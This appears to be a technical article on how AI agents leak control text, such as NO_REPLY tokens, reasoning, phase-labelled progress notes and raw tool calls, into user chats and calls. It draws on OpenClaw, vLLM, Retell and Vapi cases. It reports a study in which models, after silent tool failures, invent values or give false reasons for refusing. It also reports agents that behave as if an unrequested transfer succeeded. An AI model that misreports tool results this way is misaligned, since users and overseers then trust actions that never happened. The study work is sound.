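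The check `channel != "analysis"` hides only one named kind of text, so a message with a missing or misspelled label goes to the user. The formula shows only two named kinds, so it would hold the same message back. That could lose a real answer, but the server could record the unknown label and raise an error before a patient reads the text.

Software also has to determine what counts as a recipient. In mid-2026, vLLM treated any name beginning with "functions." as a call to one of the developer's functions. If the model left out the prefix and wrote only "move_appointment", the Responses code treated this as a function call only if the developer had registered a tool of that name. The Chat Completions code accepted almost any bare name, apart from "assistant" and the built-in tools. An invented tool name without the prefix could therefore count as a function call in Chat Completions but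 not in Responses.

### How the phase field separates notes from answers

Developers who use OpenAI's hosted models don't normally see Harmony's markers. In the Responses API, each assistant message can have a `phase` field, set to "commentary" for a progress note or "final_answer" for the finished reply. In an example from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the assistant writes a progress note saying it will inspect some logs, then identifies the fault in its final answer.

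The phase field also matters when the conversation continues. An application usually sends the earlier messages back with each new request, and OpenAI tells developers to preserve their phase values. If the application drops the field, the model may treat an old preamble as a final answer and stop early. The clinic's patient might then get only "Checking the calendar now." The appointment doesn't move, even though no parser has failed and no odd syntax appears. OpenAI's API reference gives this advice for GPT-5.3-Codex and later models, and an OpenAI guide to GPT-5.5 tells developers to check that their applications handle phase and preambles.

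Forbidding progress notes would avoid these problems, but it may also lead to more wrong tool calls. OpenAI recommends asking GPT-5.4 to explain each tool call before making it and says that this makes the calls more accurate, though its guide gives no figures. If OpenAI is right, it makes more sense for developers to let the model write the notes and to decide separately whether anyone receives them.

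Chat Completions responses can't include the phase field, which labels a message as a progress note or a final answer. OpenRouter, a company that offers many models through one API, explains that a Chat Completions response holds only one message per choice (one alternative reply). A progress note and a final answer would have to share that message, so they can't have separate labels. OpenRouter supports phase only in its version of the Responses API.

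A server can partly reconstruct the missing label. When a Chat Completions client sends earlier messages back to vLLM, vLLM labels assistant text that accompanies a tool call as commentary and other assistant text as final before passing it to the model. This works if the application kept the text and the call in the same message. If it stored "Checking the calendar now." as a separate message, vLLM would label that text as a final answer, which is much the same confusion that OpenAI warns about.

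OpenAI is moving agents away from Chat Completions, its older interface. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra still accept Chat Completions requests but can call tools only through the Responses API. The older GPT-6 Sol and the small GPT-6 Luna can call functions through Chat Completions only with reasoning turned off. Agents on the newest models should therefore receive phase labels, if their software reads them.

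### A client that ignored the label

Symfony AI is a library that connects PHP programs to OpenAI's models, among others. According to one bug report, its streaming code forwarded all text whose event type contained "output_text", which included both progress notes and final answers. The person who reported the problem saw the same content twice in the finished reply.

The library's developers could easily have missed the distinction, because the API doesn't send the phase with each piece of text. When a new item begins, the API sends an event with the item's identifier and phase. Each event that follows contains the identifier and a few words, so a client has to remember the phase and look it up for every piece.

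The report proposes doing that, and forwarding text as an answer only when its phase is "final_answer". This would stop the duplicates but could create a worse fault. OpenAI's reference allows the phase to be empty, and OpenRouter lists GPT-4o as a model that doesn't support the field. With such a model, the proposed code would forward no text to the user. Forwarding text whose phase is empty would avoid this, but users would sometimes see a progress note.

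The report quotes the faulty line and lists steps to reproduce the problem, so its diagnosis is credible. It also attributes the fault only to streaming. As with vLLM, one route through the software could mishandle a model's output while another route handled the same model's output correctly.

### Reasoning in WhatsApp replies

Software can still send text to the wrong place after the server has sorted it. For example, OpenClaw (2026) reported in its notes to version 2026.2.24 that hidden reasoning had been reaching WhatsApp users as final messages. The release blocked this and closed a similar path to iMessage.

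Just before delivery, OpenClaw's fix for WhatsApp checks whether an earlier part of the program has flagged the reply as reasoning. If so, OpenClaw sends nothing. If not, it drops the whole reply if the text begins with "reasoning:", ignoring capitals and any blank space at the start. In the accompanying tests, a reply with "Reasoning:" on its second line still goes out.

The flag is the better check because it doesn't depend on the wording. The prefix check relies on how OpenClaw usually formats reasoning, so it can miss reasoning and block real answers. Unflagged reasoning that begins "Patient has cancelled twice" would pass the check. If a student asked for an answer with the heading "Reasoning:", the software would drop the answer and record why only in the debugging log. If one reply contained both the reasoning and the answer, the user would get neither.

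OpenClaw had already blocked too much on Discord. Under one streaming setting, it withheld every block of streamed text, including ordinary answers, so users were missing replies. Version 2026.2.24 restored the answers by blocking only reasoning. The same release also had to stop reasoning from reaching WhatsApp.

### Progress notes that never arrived

A user of version 2026.1.15, when the program was still called Clawdbot, had reported a similar loss on Telegram. According to *Intermediate text before tool calls not delivered to Telegram*, the agent wrote "Let me check...", called a tool and then wrote the result. The web interface showed both texts, but Telegram received only the second. Replies without a tool call arrived normally.

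The note appeared on the web page, so the model had evidently written it and OpenClaw had stored it. It was therefore lost somewhere between OpenClaw's storage and Telegram. The user asked whether this was intended. Someone who wants only results would prefer not to receive such notes, but someone waiting several minutes for a slow tool might conclude that the agent had stopped. Nobody answered in the thread, so it is good evidence of the behaviour but doesn't show whether it was a bug.

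OpenClaw was still fixing errors of this kind months later. Its *v2026.8.1* (2026) lists one fix for progress messages that ended a task early and another for final answers that went missing after reasoning or progress updates. A third restored final replies that had been lost when they quoted an earlier update, perhaps because a filter had flagged them as duplicates. The entries are single lines without counts of affected users, but together they show that interim messages could replace final answers or cause them to disappear.

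Timing makes the decision harder, because it may not be clear that a text was only a note until the model calls another tool. When a plugin has to approve the agent's answer, OpenClaw now holds replies until the plugin returns its decision. A later answer can replace held text from an earlier step, but OpenClaw doesn't retract anything it has already sent. It still sends text labelled as commentary immediately, so labelling commentary correctly avoids a delay for the user.

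On Telegram, OpenClaw can also show progress in a draft message that it edits as it works. When the task ends, it clears the draft and sends the answer separately. The user can see that the agent is working without receiving a separate message for each update. The dental clinic can't do this because it can't edit or withdraw an ordinary SMS once the patient has it, so it has to decide beforehand whether to send "Checking the calendar now." as a text.

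## How do control words such as NO_REPLY reach a chat?

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that sent its reasoning to WhatsApp users, runs on its owner's computer. Its own description lists more than twenty messaging services, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and iMessage. The program began in November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and Willison (2026) found several name changes in its file history. By March 2026, S&P Global (2026) ranked it among the most widely deployed personal agents.

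OpenClaw's developers publish their code changes, tests and release notes, so its leaks are unusually well documented. These records are good evidence of what went wrong in the code, but they don't show how many people received a stray control word.

### Why an agent needs a way to say nothing

Most chatbots write only in reply to a message, but OpenClaw also runs on a timer to check whether anything needs its owner's attention. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, it does this every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins.

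Many of these checks find nothing worth reporting. But the model still has to end its turn, and the framework normally treats any text without a tool call as the answer. If the model wrote "Nothing new" each time, the owner would get 48 messages a day. The timer's prompt therefore tells the model to reply NO_REPLY when nothing needs attention, and OpenClaw's software should discard that reply before delivery.

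The agent can also use the word to stay out of a group conversation that doesn't concern it, or after reacting with an emoji or sending its message to a different chat.

OpenClaw's *Silent housekeeping (NO_REPLY)* describes another use for NO_REPLY, in saving memories. OpenClaw condenses a conversation when it nears the limit of what the model can process. Before that, it can run a hidden turn in which the model writes important facts to a file. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, that turn can start at 20,576. The user hasn't asked for anything, so a message about the file would confuse them.

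OpenClaw also accepts an older control word, HEARTBEAT_OK, because some owners' custom prompts still ask for it. On a timed check, the software looks for this word at the start or end of the reply and drops the whole reply if the remaining text is no longer than 300 characters. This lets a model add "all good" without disturbing anyone, but the rule would also drop "HEARTBEAT_OK The 14:00 patient has cancelled."

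### A web chat without the filter

In early 2026, OpenClaw's web chat displayed NO_REPLY as an ordinary message. Shared code filtered the word out of replies to Telegram and Discord, but the web chat streamed its text without using that code. The change *fix(webchat): filter NO_REPLY token from streaming and final replies* added two checks to the web chat, one for text still being streamed and one for the finished message.

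The web chat also displayed the word when it loaded old conversations. *fix(types): resolve pre-existing TS errors in agent-components and pairing-store* filters such entries out of the history that OpenClaw sends to the web chat and adds a second check in the browser. In May, a test release of OpenClaw (2026) stripped the word from replies that were still waiting to be sent when the program restarted.

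In each of these cases, the model wrote the control word exactly as instructed. Each new way for text to reach the chat needed its own check for it.

### A prefix that hid the word

OpenClaw lets its owner put a fixed prefix, such as "[openclaw]", before every reply. On Telegram, this prefix let the control word HEARTBEAT_OK reach the owner, because the software checked for the word only at the start and end of the text. The software drops "HEARTBEAT_OK all good", but it delivered "[openclaw] HEARTBEAT_OK all good" because the prefix had moved the word to the middle.

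The obvious remedy is to remove the prefix before checking, but the first version also removed matching letters from the start of longer words. If an owner had chosen "Hi" as the prefix, "History check complete" would have become "story check complete". OpenClaw's *fix(heartbeat): bound responsePrefix strip for ack detection* corrected this by requiring a space, a punctuation mark, a symbol or the end of the text after the prefix.

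### A control word after a real answer

Sometimes the model wrote an answer and then added NO_REPLY. The filter looked only for replies that consisted entirely of the control word, so it let these through and people saw NO_REPLY after the answer. Two test cases are "File's there. Not urgent." followed by a blank line and NO_REPLY, and a smiling emoji followed by NO_REPLY.

Version 2026.3.1 of OpenClaw (2026) fixed this by removing NO_REPLY and delivering the rest of the reply. The code in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): land #31080 from @scoootscooob* removes NO_REPLY only from the end of a reply, and only if a space or line break comes before it. It leaves "NO_REPLY -- nope" unchanged, on the assumption that a reply starting this way may be talking about the word.

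Such a reply is hard to interpret. The model may have written an answer and added the control word to mark its end, or it may have written a note to itself and added the control word so that the software would send nothing. The March fix treats the text as an answer.

For scheduled jobs, OpenClaw made the opposite choice at about the same time. It drops every piece of a job's output if any piece is an acknowledgement such as HEARTBEAT_OK and none contains media. In the test for that change, a job produces "Checked inbox and calendar. Nothing actionable yet." and then HEARTBEAT_OK as a separate piece of text, and the software sends neither. This is sensible for a routine check, but if one piece contained a real warning, the owner would not receive it.

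### The word "NO" during streaming

The next leak involved only part of the control word. The web chat received streamed text as a growing string, such as "NO", "NO_", "NO_RE" and finally "NO_REPLY". The filter matched only the complete word, so the person could see "NO" while the agent was trying to stay silent.

Since version 2026.1.10, OpenClaw had suppressed streamed drafts that began with NO_REPLY, but this safeguard couldn't catch a draft that contained only "NO".

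The fragment could also remain after streaming ended, because the old code rejected the complete control word without storing it. The last stored text was therefore a fragment, which could become the final message. OpenClaw's *Gateway*, a change made shortly after version 2026.3.1, stores every update before checking whether to show it.

The remedy is to hold back text for as long as it could still become the control word. Let w be NO_REPLY, and let b be everything received so far, in capitals and without surrounding spaces. The software should hold the text while

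w = b + s for some string s, which may be empty

This means that b is either the beginning of the word or the whole word. The procedure has four steps.

1. Add each new piece of text to the stored reply.
2. If b could still become NO_REPLY, show nothing.
3. At the first mismatch, show everything held so far and stream the rest normally.
4. If the model finishes before any mismatch, send nothing if b is exactly NO_REPLY. Otherwise, deliver the held text.

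Here is the procedure on three replies. The division into pieces is only an example, since a model may split its text differently.

| Pieces from the model | What the software holds | What appears during streaming | Final message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "NO", "_RE", "PLY" | All three pieces | Nothing | None |
| "No", ", Tuesday", " is full" | "No", until the comma arrives | "No, Tuesday", then " is full" | "No, Tuesday is full" |
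| "No" | "No", until the model finishes | Nothing | "No" |

The second reply is barely delayed. The software never holds more than eight characters, not counting spaces, and a reply that starts with any letter other than N appears immediately.

The last step matters most for the third reply. If a patient asks whether Tuesday is free, "No" is a complete answer, but code that discarded every fragment of NO_REPLY would lose it. OpenClaw's tests include this case and require the final "No" to arrive.

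The software ignores capitalization when it checks for the control word, because a model may write no_reply. It therefore has to hold back "No", which could be the start of the control word. A control word that started with an unusual character would almost never delay a real answer, but a model might reproduce it less reliably.

Holding back the start of a reply doesn't help when the control word comes at the end. If the model streams "File's there. Not urgent." and then adds NO_REPLY, that text is already on the screen before the software sees the control word. CoClaw (2026) describes this on Telegram, where text that should have stayed hidden appeared briefly in the live preview before OpenClaw removed it. The guide attributes this to the preview and the final reply using separate delivery paths. The only complete remedy is to wait for the end of the reply before showing any of it, which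 gives up the benefit of streaming.

### Scheduled jobs that announced their silence

OpenClaw can run a job on a schedule and announce the result in a chat. This feature first lost messages and then leaked the control word.

Originally, the job's result passed through another agent turn in the conversation due to receive it. If that agent answered NO_REPLY, the result disappeared without an error. *fix(cron): direct-deliver thread and topic announce targets* avoided this for forum topics by sending the result directly. After version 2026.3.7, *Fix cron text announce delivery for Telegram targets* also moved ordinary text announcements to the code that sends messages. Until then, OpenClaw had sometimes recorded an announcement as delivered when nothing had reached Telegram.

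The direct route checked for HEARTBEAT_OK but not for NO_REPLY, so a job with nothing to report could send its owner the text "NO_REPLY". A proposed change to OpenClaw adds the missing check and includes tests for ordinary Telegram chats and forum topics. It also stops OpenClaw from recording an intentionally silent result as delivered.

SynapseAI's *NO_REPLY leaks to user during pre-compaction memory flush*, a page in a database of fixes for agent errors, describes the same symptom but attributes it to a failure in Telegram's interface. This is unlikely, since such a failure would have stopped the message from arriving. The page's workaround is to turn off automatic delivery and let the agent send important news with its messaging tool, but this may not work because version 2026.3.1 had disabled that tool for jobs with delivery turned off.

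Another change, meant to fix lost messages, nearly caused a leak. It was supposed to make OpenClaw send a result directly whenever an announcement failed. The first version treated every undelivered result as a failure, including those the software had deliberately withheld, so it would have sent text that an earlier check had suppressed. OpenClaw's *fix(agents): bypass pendingDescendantRuns guard for cron announce delivery* added a record of whether the software had tried to send the announcement. OpenClaw now sends the result directly only if it tried and failed.

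That mistake is easy to make because deliberate silence and failure both end with no message sent. Later code can tell them apart only if an earlier step recorded the reason.

### Filters that lose real messages

Removing control text can damage the message around it. OpenClaw puts internal tags around some final answers and removes them before delivery. Wu Long's *The &lt;final&gt; Tag That Ate Your Response* describes a bug in which this removal also deleted three lines of a six-line answer before it reached the client, although the stored session contained all six.

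The streamed output shows roughly where the code failed to separate the tags from the answer. Streaming had split the tags across pieces, as it had split NO_REPLY. The first piece was only an opening angle bracket, the second began mid-sentence, and the third ended with the first two characters of a closing tag.

Tags are harder to handle than a control word that has to fill the whole reply. A tag can begin anywhere, so the software has to pause at every angle bracket until it knows whether a tag follows. It also has to recognise each variation. The May test release of OpenClaw, for example, added support for self-closing tags and tags with attributes.

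A control tag can also stop a message from reaching the user. In *When Mattermost agents looked silent, the real culprit was not replyToMode*, linou518 describes agents that seemed to ignore private messages on Mattermost, a workplace chat service. The model had included a tag in its replies that asked OpenClaw to send them as replies in a thread. The server didn't allow thread replies, so it rejected them with an HTTP 400 error, which the users didn't see.

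The owner had already turned threading off in OpenClaw's settings, but the tag in the text overrode the setting. linou518 told the agents not to write such tags and reset their conversations so that they wouldn't copy old ones. linou518 also repaired model and login settings, so the account doesn't show how much the first two changes helped. But the logged error mentions disabled thread replies, which supports the diagnosis.

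On iMessage, the same kind of tag instead leaked into the text people saw. Version 2026.3.28 of OpenClaw (2026) fixed this by passing the reply target as separate data and removing any stray tags. Passing the target separately is the better solution because the software doesn't need to find an instruction inside the message.

### The rule in November 2026

OpenClaw changed how it handled NO_REPLY several times during the year. In mid-2026, OpenClaw's *Messages* said that the software replaced a bare NO_REPLY with a short visible message in private chats. This makes some sense because someone who writes directly to an assistant usually expects an answer, but it produces an unnecessary message when the agent has already responded with an emoji. By September, OpenClaw was dropping a bare NO_REPLY in every kind of conversation.

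The November edition of OpenClaw's *Messages* sets out a much more exact rule. A reply counts as a request for silence only if it is complete and its entire text is NO_REPLY, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. NO_REPLY doesn't count if the model was cut off or still had a tool call to finish. An empty reply doesn't count either when the user should get an answer.

The software makes two exceptions for mixed replies. If NO_REPLY is alone on the first line, the software removes that line and delivers the rest. Otherwise, if NO_REPLY is alone on the last line that contains text, the software removes it and delivers what comes before. It treats almost every other form of the word as ordinary text.

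The following comparison uses the code and release notes from March and the documentation from November.

| The model's complete reply | What the person received in March | What the person receives in November |
|---|---|---|
| NO_REPLY | Nothing | Nothing |
| "File's there. Not urgent.", then NO_REPLY on its own line | "File's there. Not urgent." | "File's there. Not urgent." |
| NO_REPLY on its own line, then "Tuesday is full." | Both lines | "Tuesday is full." |
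| 😄 NO_REPLY | 😄 | 😄 NO_REPLY |
| {"action":"NO_REPLY"} | Nothing, from version 2026.3.28 | {"action":"NO_REPLY"} |

The last two rows are deliberate regressions. OpenClaw added code in March to hide both forms, and under the November rule they appear again.

The rule also moves the decision to the code that finishes the reply, which determines once whether the reply is visible or silent and records the result with it. The delivery layer and the chat apps follow that record without examining the text again. When OpenClaw loads old conversations, it uses the recorded decision if there is one, and otherwise applies the exact test to the assistant's original text. It never treats a user's text as a request for silence.

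A recorded decision addresses the common cause of several leaks. The web chat and the scheduled jobs each depended on a separate check, and a missing check was enough to expose the control word. With a recorded decision, a new delivery route only has to read one value, so its developers don't need to reproduce the rules for spaces, capitals and line breaks. The route could still ignore the value.

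The record also allows the agent to mention its own control word. Suppose an owner asks which word makes the agent stay silent. If the model replies only "NO_REPLY", the owner gets nothing. If it writes the word twice, on separate lines, the software removes the first and delivers the second. The record marks the second as visible, so a later filter should not delete it.

### The cost of showing near misses

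The exact rule depends on the model writing the word exactly. "NO_REPLY." with a full stop reaches the user, and so does the word in quotation marks. On a timer, even a small error rate would be noticeable. If a model added a full stop on 1% of its silent replies and had nothing to report at any of the day's 48 checks, the chance of at least one stray message that day would be

1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 38%

Both the 1% and the independence of the errors are assumptions. OpenClaw doesn't publish how often models misspell the word, so it isn't clear whether the November rule has increased or reduced the total number of leaks.

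Even so, the rule is probably right for a personal assistant. An owner who sees "NO_REPLY." is briefly puzzled and can report it, but may never find out if the assistant silently drops an answer. A looser filter would catch more misspellings, but each new pattern could also match a real message, as the prefix "Hi" matched "History".

The trade-off is worse for the dental clinic, whose patients don't know what NO_REPLY means and can't fix the agent. The clinic would do better to avoid relying on a control word from the model where possible. OpenClaw partly does this for its hidden maintenance turns. Because it is set beforehand that nobody should see their output, the software suppresses streamed text and attachments without waiting for a control word.

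The timed checks can't work that way, because only the model can judge whether something needs attention. For these, OpenClaw provides a tool called heartbeat_respond, in which the model sets the notify field to false to stay silent, or to true with the text of an alert. A call to this tool overrides any text in the reply, so a misplaced full stop no longer matters. OpenClaw also has a mode in which the agent can speak only through a messaging tool and stays silent by not calling it.

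The remaining risk with heartbeat_respond is that the model writes the tool call as ordinary text, as GPT-4.1 did on the insurance call. OpenClaw would then find no structured answer and use the text instead, which wouldn't match NO_REPLY either.

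## What harm does a leaked command do?

A stray NO_REPLY usually only puzzles the person who receives it. A leaked tool call can do more damage, because it may mean that something the person asked for didn't happen. The text may also contain private information or reach a stranger. Even an otherwise harmless leak can make a caller doubt that the service works.

### Actions that never happen

Suppose the clinic's patient takes `move_appointment{"id": 4417, "time": "Tue 14:00"}` for a confirmation. Unlike the man on Whelan's insurance call, who knew he was still waiting for an adviser, the patient doesn't know that the appointment hasn't been moved. The patient misses the original appointment, arrives on Tuesday and finds that the clinic has no booking. The clinic doesn't learn of the problem until then either, because the framework recorded no error.

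A leak doesn't always stop the action. In *Assistant verbally says a Tool Call Instruction*, a thread in Vapi's support forum, a developer lists four calls in which an agent read out its instruction to transfer the caller. One transfer succeeded and three failed. Somebody therefore has to check the calendar or the phone log to find out whether the action took place.

The model may also carry on as if the command had run. In *Agent speaks the transfer announcement but never executes the transfer tool*, pkostadinov describes Retell agents on GPT-4.1 that look up a phone number and are then supposed to transfer the caller. In some calls the agent asked the caller to hold, behaved as if the transfer were under way and eventually ended the call. No call syntax leaked, so this is a related failure rather than a leaked command. Retell's staff later found the cause in most of the 16 calls they examined.

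In all 16, the model had replied with text and never requested the transfer. In 13 of them, one agent had earlier handed the conversation to another. Retell's software put the record of that handover, which began "TRANSFER SUCCESSFUL", after the phone number, so the transfer appeared to be done. pkostadinov had replayed the failing conversations thousands of times, and the model requested the transfer every time because those tests put the records in the correct order.

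A model's only information about what its tools have done is the text that software gives it. In the Retell calls, that text contained a misplaced report of success. After a command leaks, the text contains the command but no error message.

### What models say when a tool fails

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured what a model tells the user when a tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin result, across 16 fictional systems. The model had to call a tool, and every call, including retries, returned the same useless response. The main results cover the 688 requests that fell within the tool's stated purpose.

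A second model sorted the replies into four groups. An honest report says that the lookup failed. A fabrication gives a value without a warning, whether the model invented it or repeated garbled data. An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as a lack of access to account balances. A hedged reply gives a value with a warning, which happened once in 5,111 replies. The researchers counted two of these groups as dishonest:

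dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all replies

The main model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave dishonest replies to 97 of the 688 requests (14.10%) when a short prompt told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.17%.

The results depended mostly on whether the tool signalled the failure by returning the status "error". In an unsignalled failure, the tool returned the status "ok" but no usable value. Each row here covers 86 requests.

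| What the tool returned | Signalled? | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Yes | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Yes | 0.0% |
| A response cut off before the value | No | 3.5% |
| An empty result | No | 8.1% |
| Data without the necessary field | No | 14.0% |
| Outdated information | No | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters | No | 23.3% |
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | No | 45.3% |

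Gemini was honest about all 172 signalled failures and dishonest about 19% of the 516 unsignalled ones. The gap is convincing for this model, but the exact rates may not hold for other models. The tools were simple stand-ins, the grading model came from the same family as the main one, and one person checked its labels on only 30 replies. The three other models in the study also date from 2025.

Sethi and colleagues did not test leaked calls. In every trial the tool received the request and returned something, whereas after a leak the tool usually receives no request. A leak is like an unsignalled failure because no error reaches the model. But Gemini made few false statements when a response stopped before the value, so a model might also notice that a result never arrived. If the clinic's patient writes back "So is it done?", the agent might say that it doesn't know, or it might confirm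 a move that never took place. The study gives reason to worry about a false confirmation but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

The researchers also reduced false answers by telling the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, and to choose FAILED if the tool had returned nothing usable. This cut the dishonest rate to 0.87%, with 92 replies improving and one getting worse. They attribute the drop to the model having an approved alternative to answering. They checked the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

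For a messaging agent, though, the status line is also text meant for software, and the patient will receive it too unless the delivery layer removes it.

### Instructions and identifiers

Some leaks reveal the developer's instructions to the model. andrew3, in *Tool-call instruction template is read aloud as part of the agent's speech*, describes test calls to a Retell agent that answers questions in Japanese about a venue. When a caller asked about smoking in the restaurant, the agent said in Japanese that it would check the rules, then said in English, "Now you are invoking function tool", followed by the tool's long identifier.

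The agent then read out its instruction for what to say while the tool ran, including the sample sentence, and repeated the Japanese reply and the English text. In another call, about whether a baby could use the pool, the caller heard a shorter English fragment between two versions of the same Japanese sentence. The fault occurred in at least two of about eight test calls.

andrew3 suspected that Retell's software was joining the instruction to the speech. Retell's staff checked the logs and concluded that the model, GPT-5.1, had repeated its prompt, which they considered more likely with that model than with GPT-4.1, especially outside English. They also admitted that Retell's own prompt for tool calls was a bit unclear and promised to change it. The model may have made the mistake, but Retell had supplied some of the words it repeated.

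On the Vapi calls with mixed results, the developer had told the agent to "silently" call the transfer function with a given phone number. On the latest call, the agent announced that it was silently calling the function and read out the number. This could harm a company that doesn't want every caller to have a direct line to its staff.

The security non-profit OWASP (2026) covers such disclosures in its current list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition had an entry for leaked system prompts, which the new edition, published in August, widens to "hidden context exposure" to include tool descriptions and developers' instructions. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, developers should keep passwords and access tokens out of this material and assume that people can discover it.

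Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the severity of such exposure runs from informational to critical. The Japanese calls probably belong near the bottom of that range, because a tool's identifier is little use to a caller unless the system behind the tool accepts requests without checking who sent them.

### Personal data in arguments

The clinic's leaked command contains only a booking number and a time, but other tool calls contain much more. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested 20 everyday requests that included personal details, such as one for the weather near the user's doctor. It compared a default prompt with one that asked the model to protect privacy, across 120 API calls. With the default prompt, 81–88% of tool calls contained at least one private detail that the task didn't need. With the privacy prompt, more than a third did even in the best case.

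The sample is small, and the researchers chose requests that contained personal information, so ordinary tool calls may contain less of it. Leaking details back to the person who supplied them also reveals nothing new to that person. The risk is greater when an agent takes details from a company's records or passes them to other agents.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) studied that second case with 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, but the task needed only three. When several agents worked together, unneeded private data appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs and in the messages between agents in 68.8%. *AgentLeak* also describes a real healthcare system whose scheduling agent produced a confirmation that contained no unneeded private data but sent the patient's complete medical record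 to another agent.

These figures measure exposure rather than harm, because the study counts an unneeded field in an internal message as a leak even if nobody outside the system reads it. Half of the scenarios included an attack, and the five models date from 2024. The comparison still matters for misdelivered text. If software sends a patient a message that one agent wrote for another, that message is more likely to contain private data than the answer it replaced.

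Private data can also appear in reasoning. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Green and colleagues found that reasoning models often included sensitive user data in their reasoning even when the final answer was safe. OpenAI separately warns that analysis text may contain harmful content.

According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP's current entry on sensitive information disclosure also includes tool-call arguments and reasoning among the places where data can leak. Under that guidance, developers should apply the same redaction rules to them as to the answer. This is sensible because a single parser error can deliver an argument as the answer. But a tool often needs the private detail to work, so redaction can't remove everything that might leak.

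### Messages that can't be taken back

In most of the threads, the person who received the stray text was the one the agent was already serving. None of the threads describes a command leak that exposed a customer's data to a stranger. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* includes a scenario in which one user receives another's personal data, but it is hypothetical.

Someone other than the patient could easily see a text message. The clinic may have an old number that now belongs to somebody else, or a relative may see the message on the patient's locked phone. A normal reminder would disclose that the patient has a dental appointment, but a leaked tool call might also disclose a diagnosis or an unpaid bill.

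The clinic can do little once the message has been sent. It can't recall an SMS, and an agent can't take back something said on a phone call. Some chat apps let the sender delete a message, but the recipient may already have read or copied it.

Seeking help to fix a leak can spread the data further. *Unexpected Behavior* (estefania_hl, 2026) describes a Spanish-language call in June for a perfume shop. When the caller asked about an order, the agent ran a tool, then read out an internal order number, part of a reference, pieces of a web address and nonsense. It seems to have leaked the tool's result more than the command. The order number was the caller's own, so the call itself disclosed little. But to get help, the developer posted the log in Vapi's public support forum with the caller's first name and the order number. Adeel, by contrast, removed client details from a screenshot and asked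 to send the call's identifier to Retell privately.

Vapi's staff advised the developer to return less data from the tool and to forbid the agent to read technical details aloud. The developer made both changes, but the fault came back in a test on 9 June, five days after the original call.

### Confidence in the service

The perfume shop's caller hung up within a minute of asking about the order. The caller seems to have lost confidence, though the log doesn't record a reason. The developer first noticed the fault during tests, so the caller may not have been a real customer.

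The other evidence comes from developers. Adeel wrote that the stray JSON "makes the agent sound broken" on live calls. andrew3 decided to use GPT-4.1 for real callers and keep GPT-5.1 for testing. Neither thread includes a caller's opinion, and nobody in these threads measured whether customers came back.

Leaked commands seem likely to reduce trust somewhat. A patient who receives a command by text may ignore the clinic's next reminder, or phone to check every booking, which takes up staff time the agent was supposed to save.

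The odd message at least gives the patient a reason to check whether the appointment was moved, which a false confirmation such as "You're booked for Tuesday at 14:00" would not. A developer who hides stray commands without making the actions run may therefore get fewer complaints but cause more missed appointments.

### Which leaks are most serious

It makes sense to rate the disclosure and the missed action separately and use the worse rating, because a text that discloses nothing can still leave somebody without urgent help. These examples from the clinic, and one from a personal assistant, assume that the requested action didn't run. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

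| What leaked | Who received it | Was the action urgent? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO_REPLY | The assistant's owner | There was no action | Low |
| A command to move an appointment | The patient | No, the appointment is next month | Low |
| A command to move an appointment | The patient | Yes, the appointment is tomorrow | Medium |
| A tool call that includes a diagnosis | A stranger with the patient's old number | No | High |
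| A request for a dentist to ring about swelling that affects breathing | The patient | Yes | Critical |

The last message contains nothing new for the patient, but it is the most dangerous because the patient may wait for a call that nobody will make. A working password or access token would be as dangerous even if the action wasn't urgent and the recipient was an ordinary customer, since the clinic can't know who else will see it.

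### Why there is no rate of harm

The public record of command leaks consists of support threads and bug trackers, so the rate of harm can't be calculated from it. Developers post when they need help, usually about their worst calls, and rarely report what happened to the caller afterwards. Callers who hang up don't normally file bug reports either. If an action fails but the agent tells the caller it succeeded, perhaps no one knows there is anything to report.

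There are also very few threads compared with the number of calls. OpenAI (2026) reported in October that Retell handles more than 100 million calls a month for over 4,000 businesses. If one call in a million leaked a command, there would be about 100 leaks a month. A handful of threads is consistent with that rate and with much higher or lower ones.

OWASP's incident data doesn't show how much harm leaked commands do. For its 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and classified 6,639 of them, but Respan says the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. A caller who hears the name of a function is unlikely to report it to any of these databases.

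Even a company with good logs can miscount failed transfers. Between 28 August and 2 September, pkostadinov found 20,227 calls in which an agent looked up a transfer number. In 153 of them (0.8%), no transfer followed, and pkostadinov assumed these customers were promised a transfer and never got through. Retell then examined 152 calls that the same test flagged in a later week. The caller had hung up in 117 of them, mostly during the announcement, and had said something new in 23. In the other 12, the lookup had failed. Retell found no silent transfer failures.

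Retell has an interest in that finding, and its staff had already given pkostadinov two other explanations that turned out to be wrong. The final review did use request logs that the customer couldn't see, but it came after Retell had corrected the order of the records, so it doesn't settle what happened in the first 153 calls. Still, the number of flagged calls barely changed between the two periods, which suggests that most of them were never failed transfers.

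## Should software execute tool calls that it finds in text?

If the clinic's software had found the command in the failed reply and executed it, the appointment would have moved to Tuesday and the patient would never have seen the odd text. This is call recovery, an ordinary feature of agent software. *Module tool_call_parser*, the manual for one such component, describes converting calls in text into structured ones so that an agent works with any server. CAMEL-AI's *camel.parsers.mcp tool call parser* lists similar functions. But text that looks like a command may only mention one, and executing it could cancel an appointment that nobody wanted cancelled.

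### How PDE-Agents recovers calls

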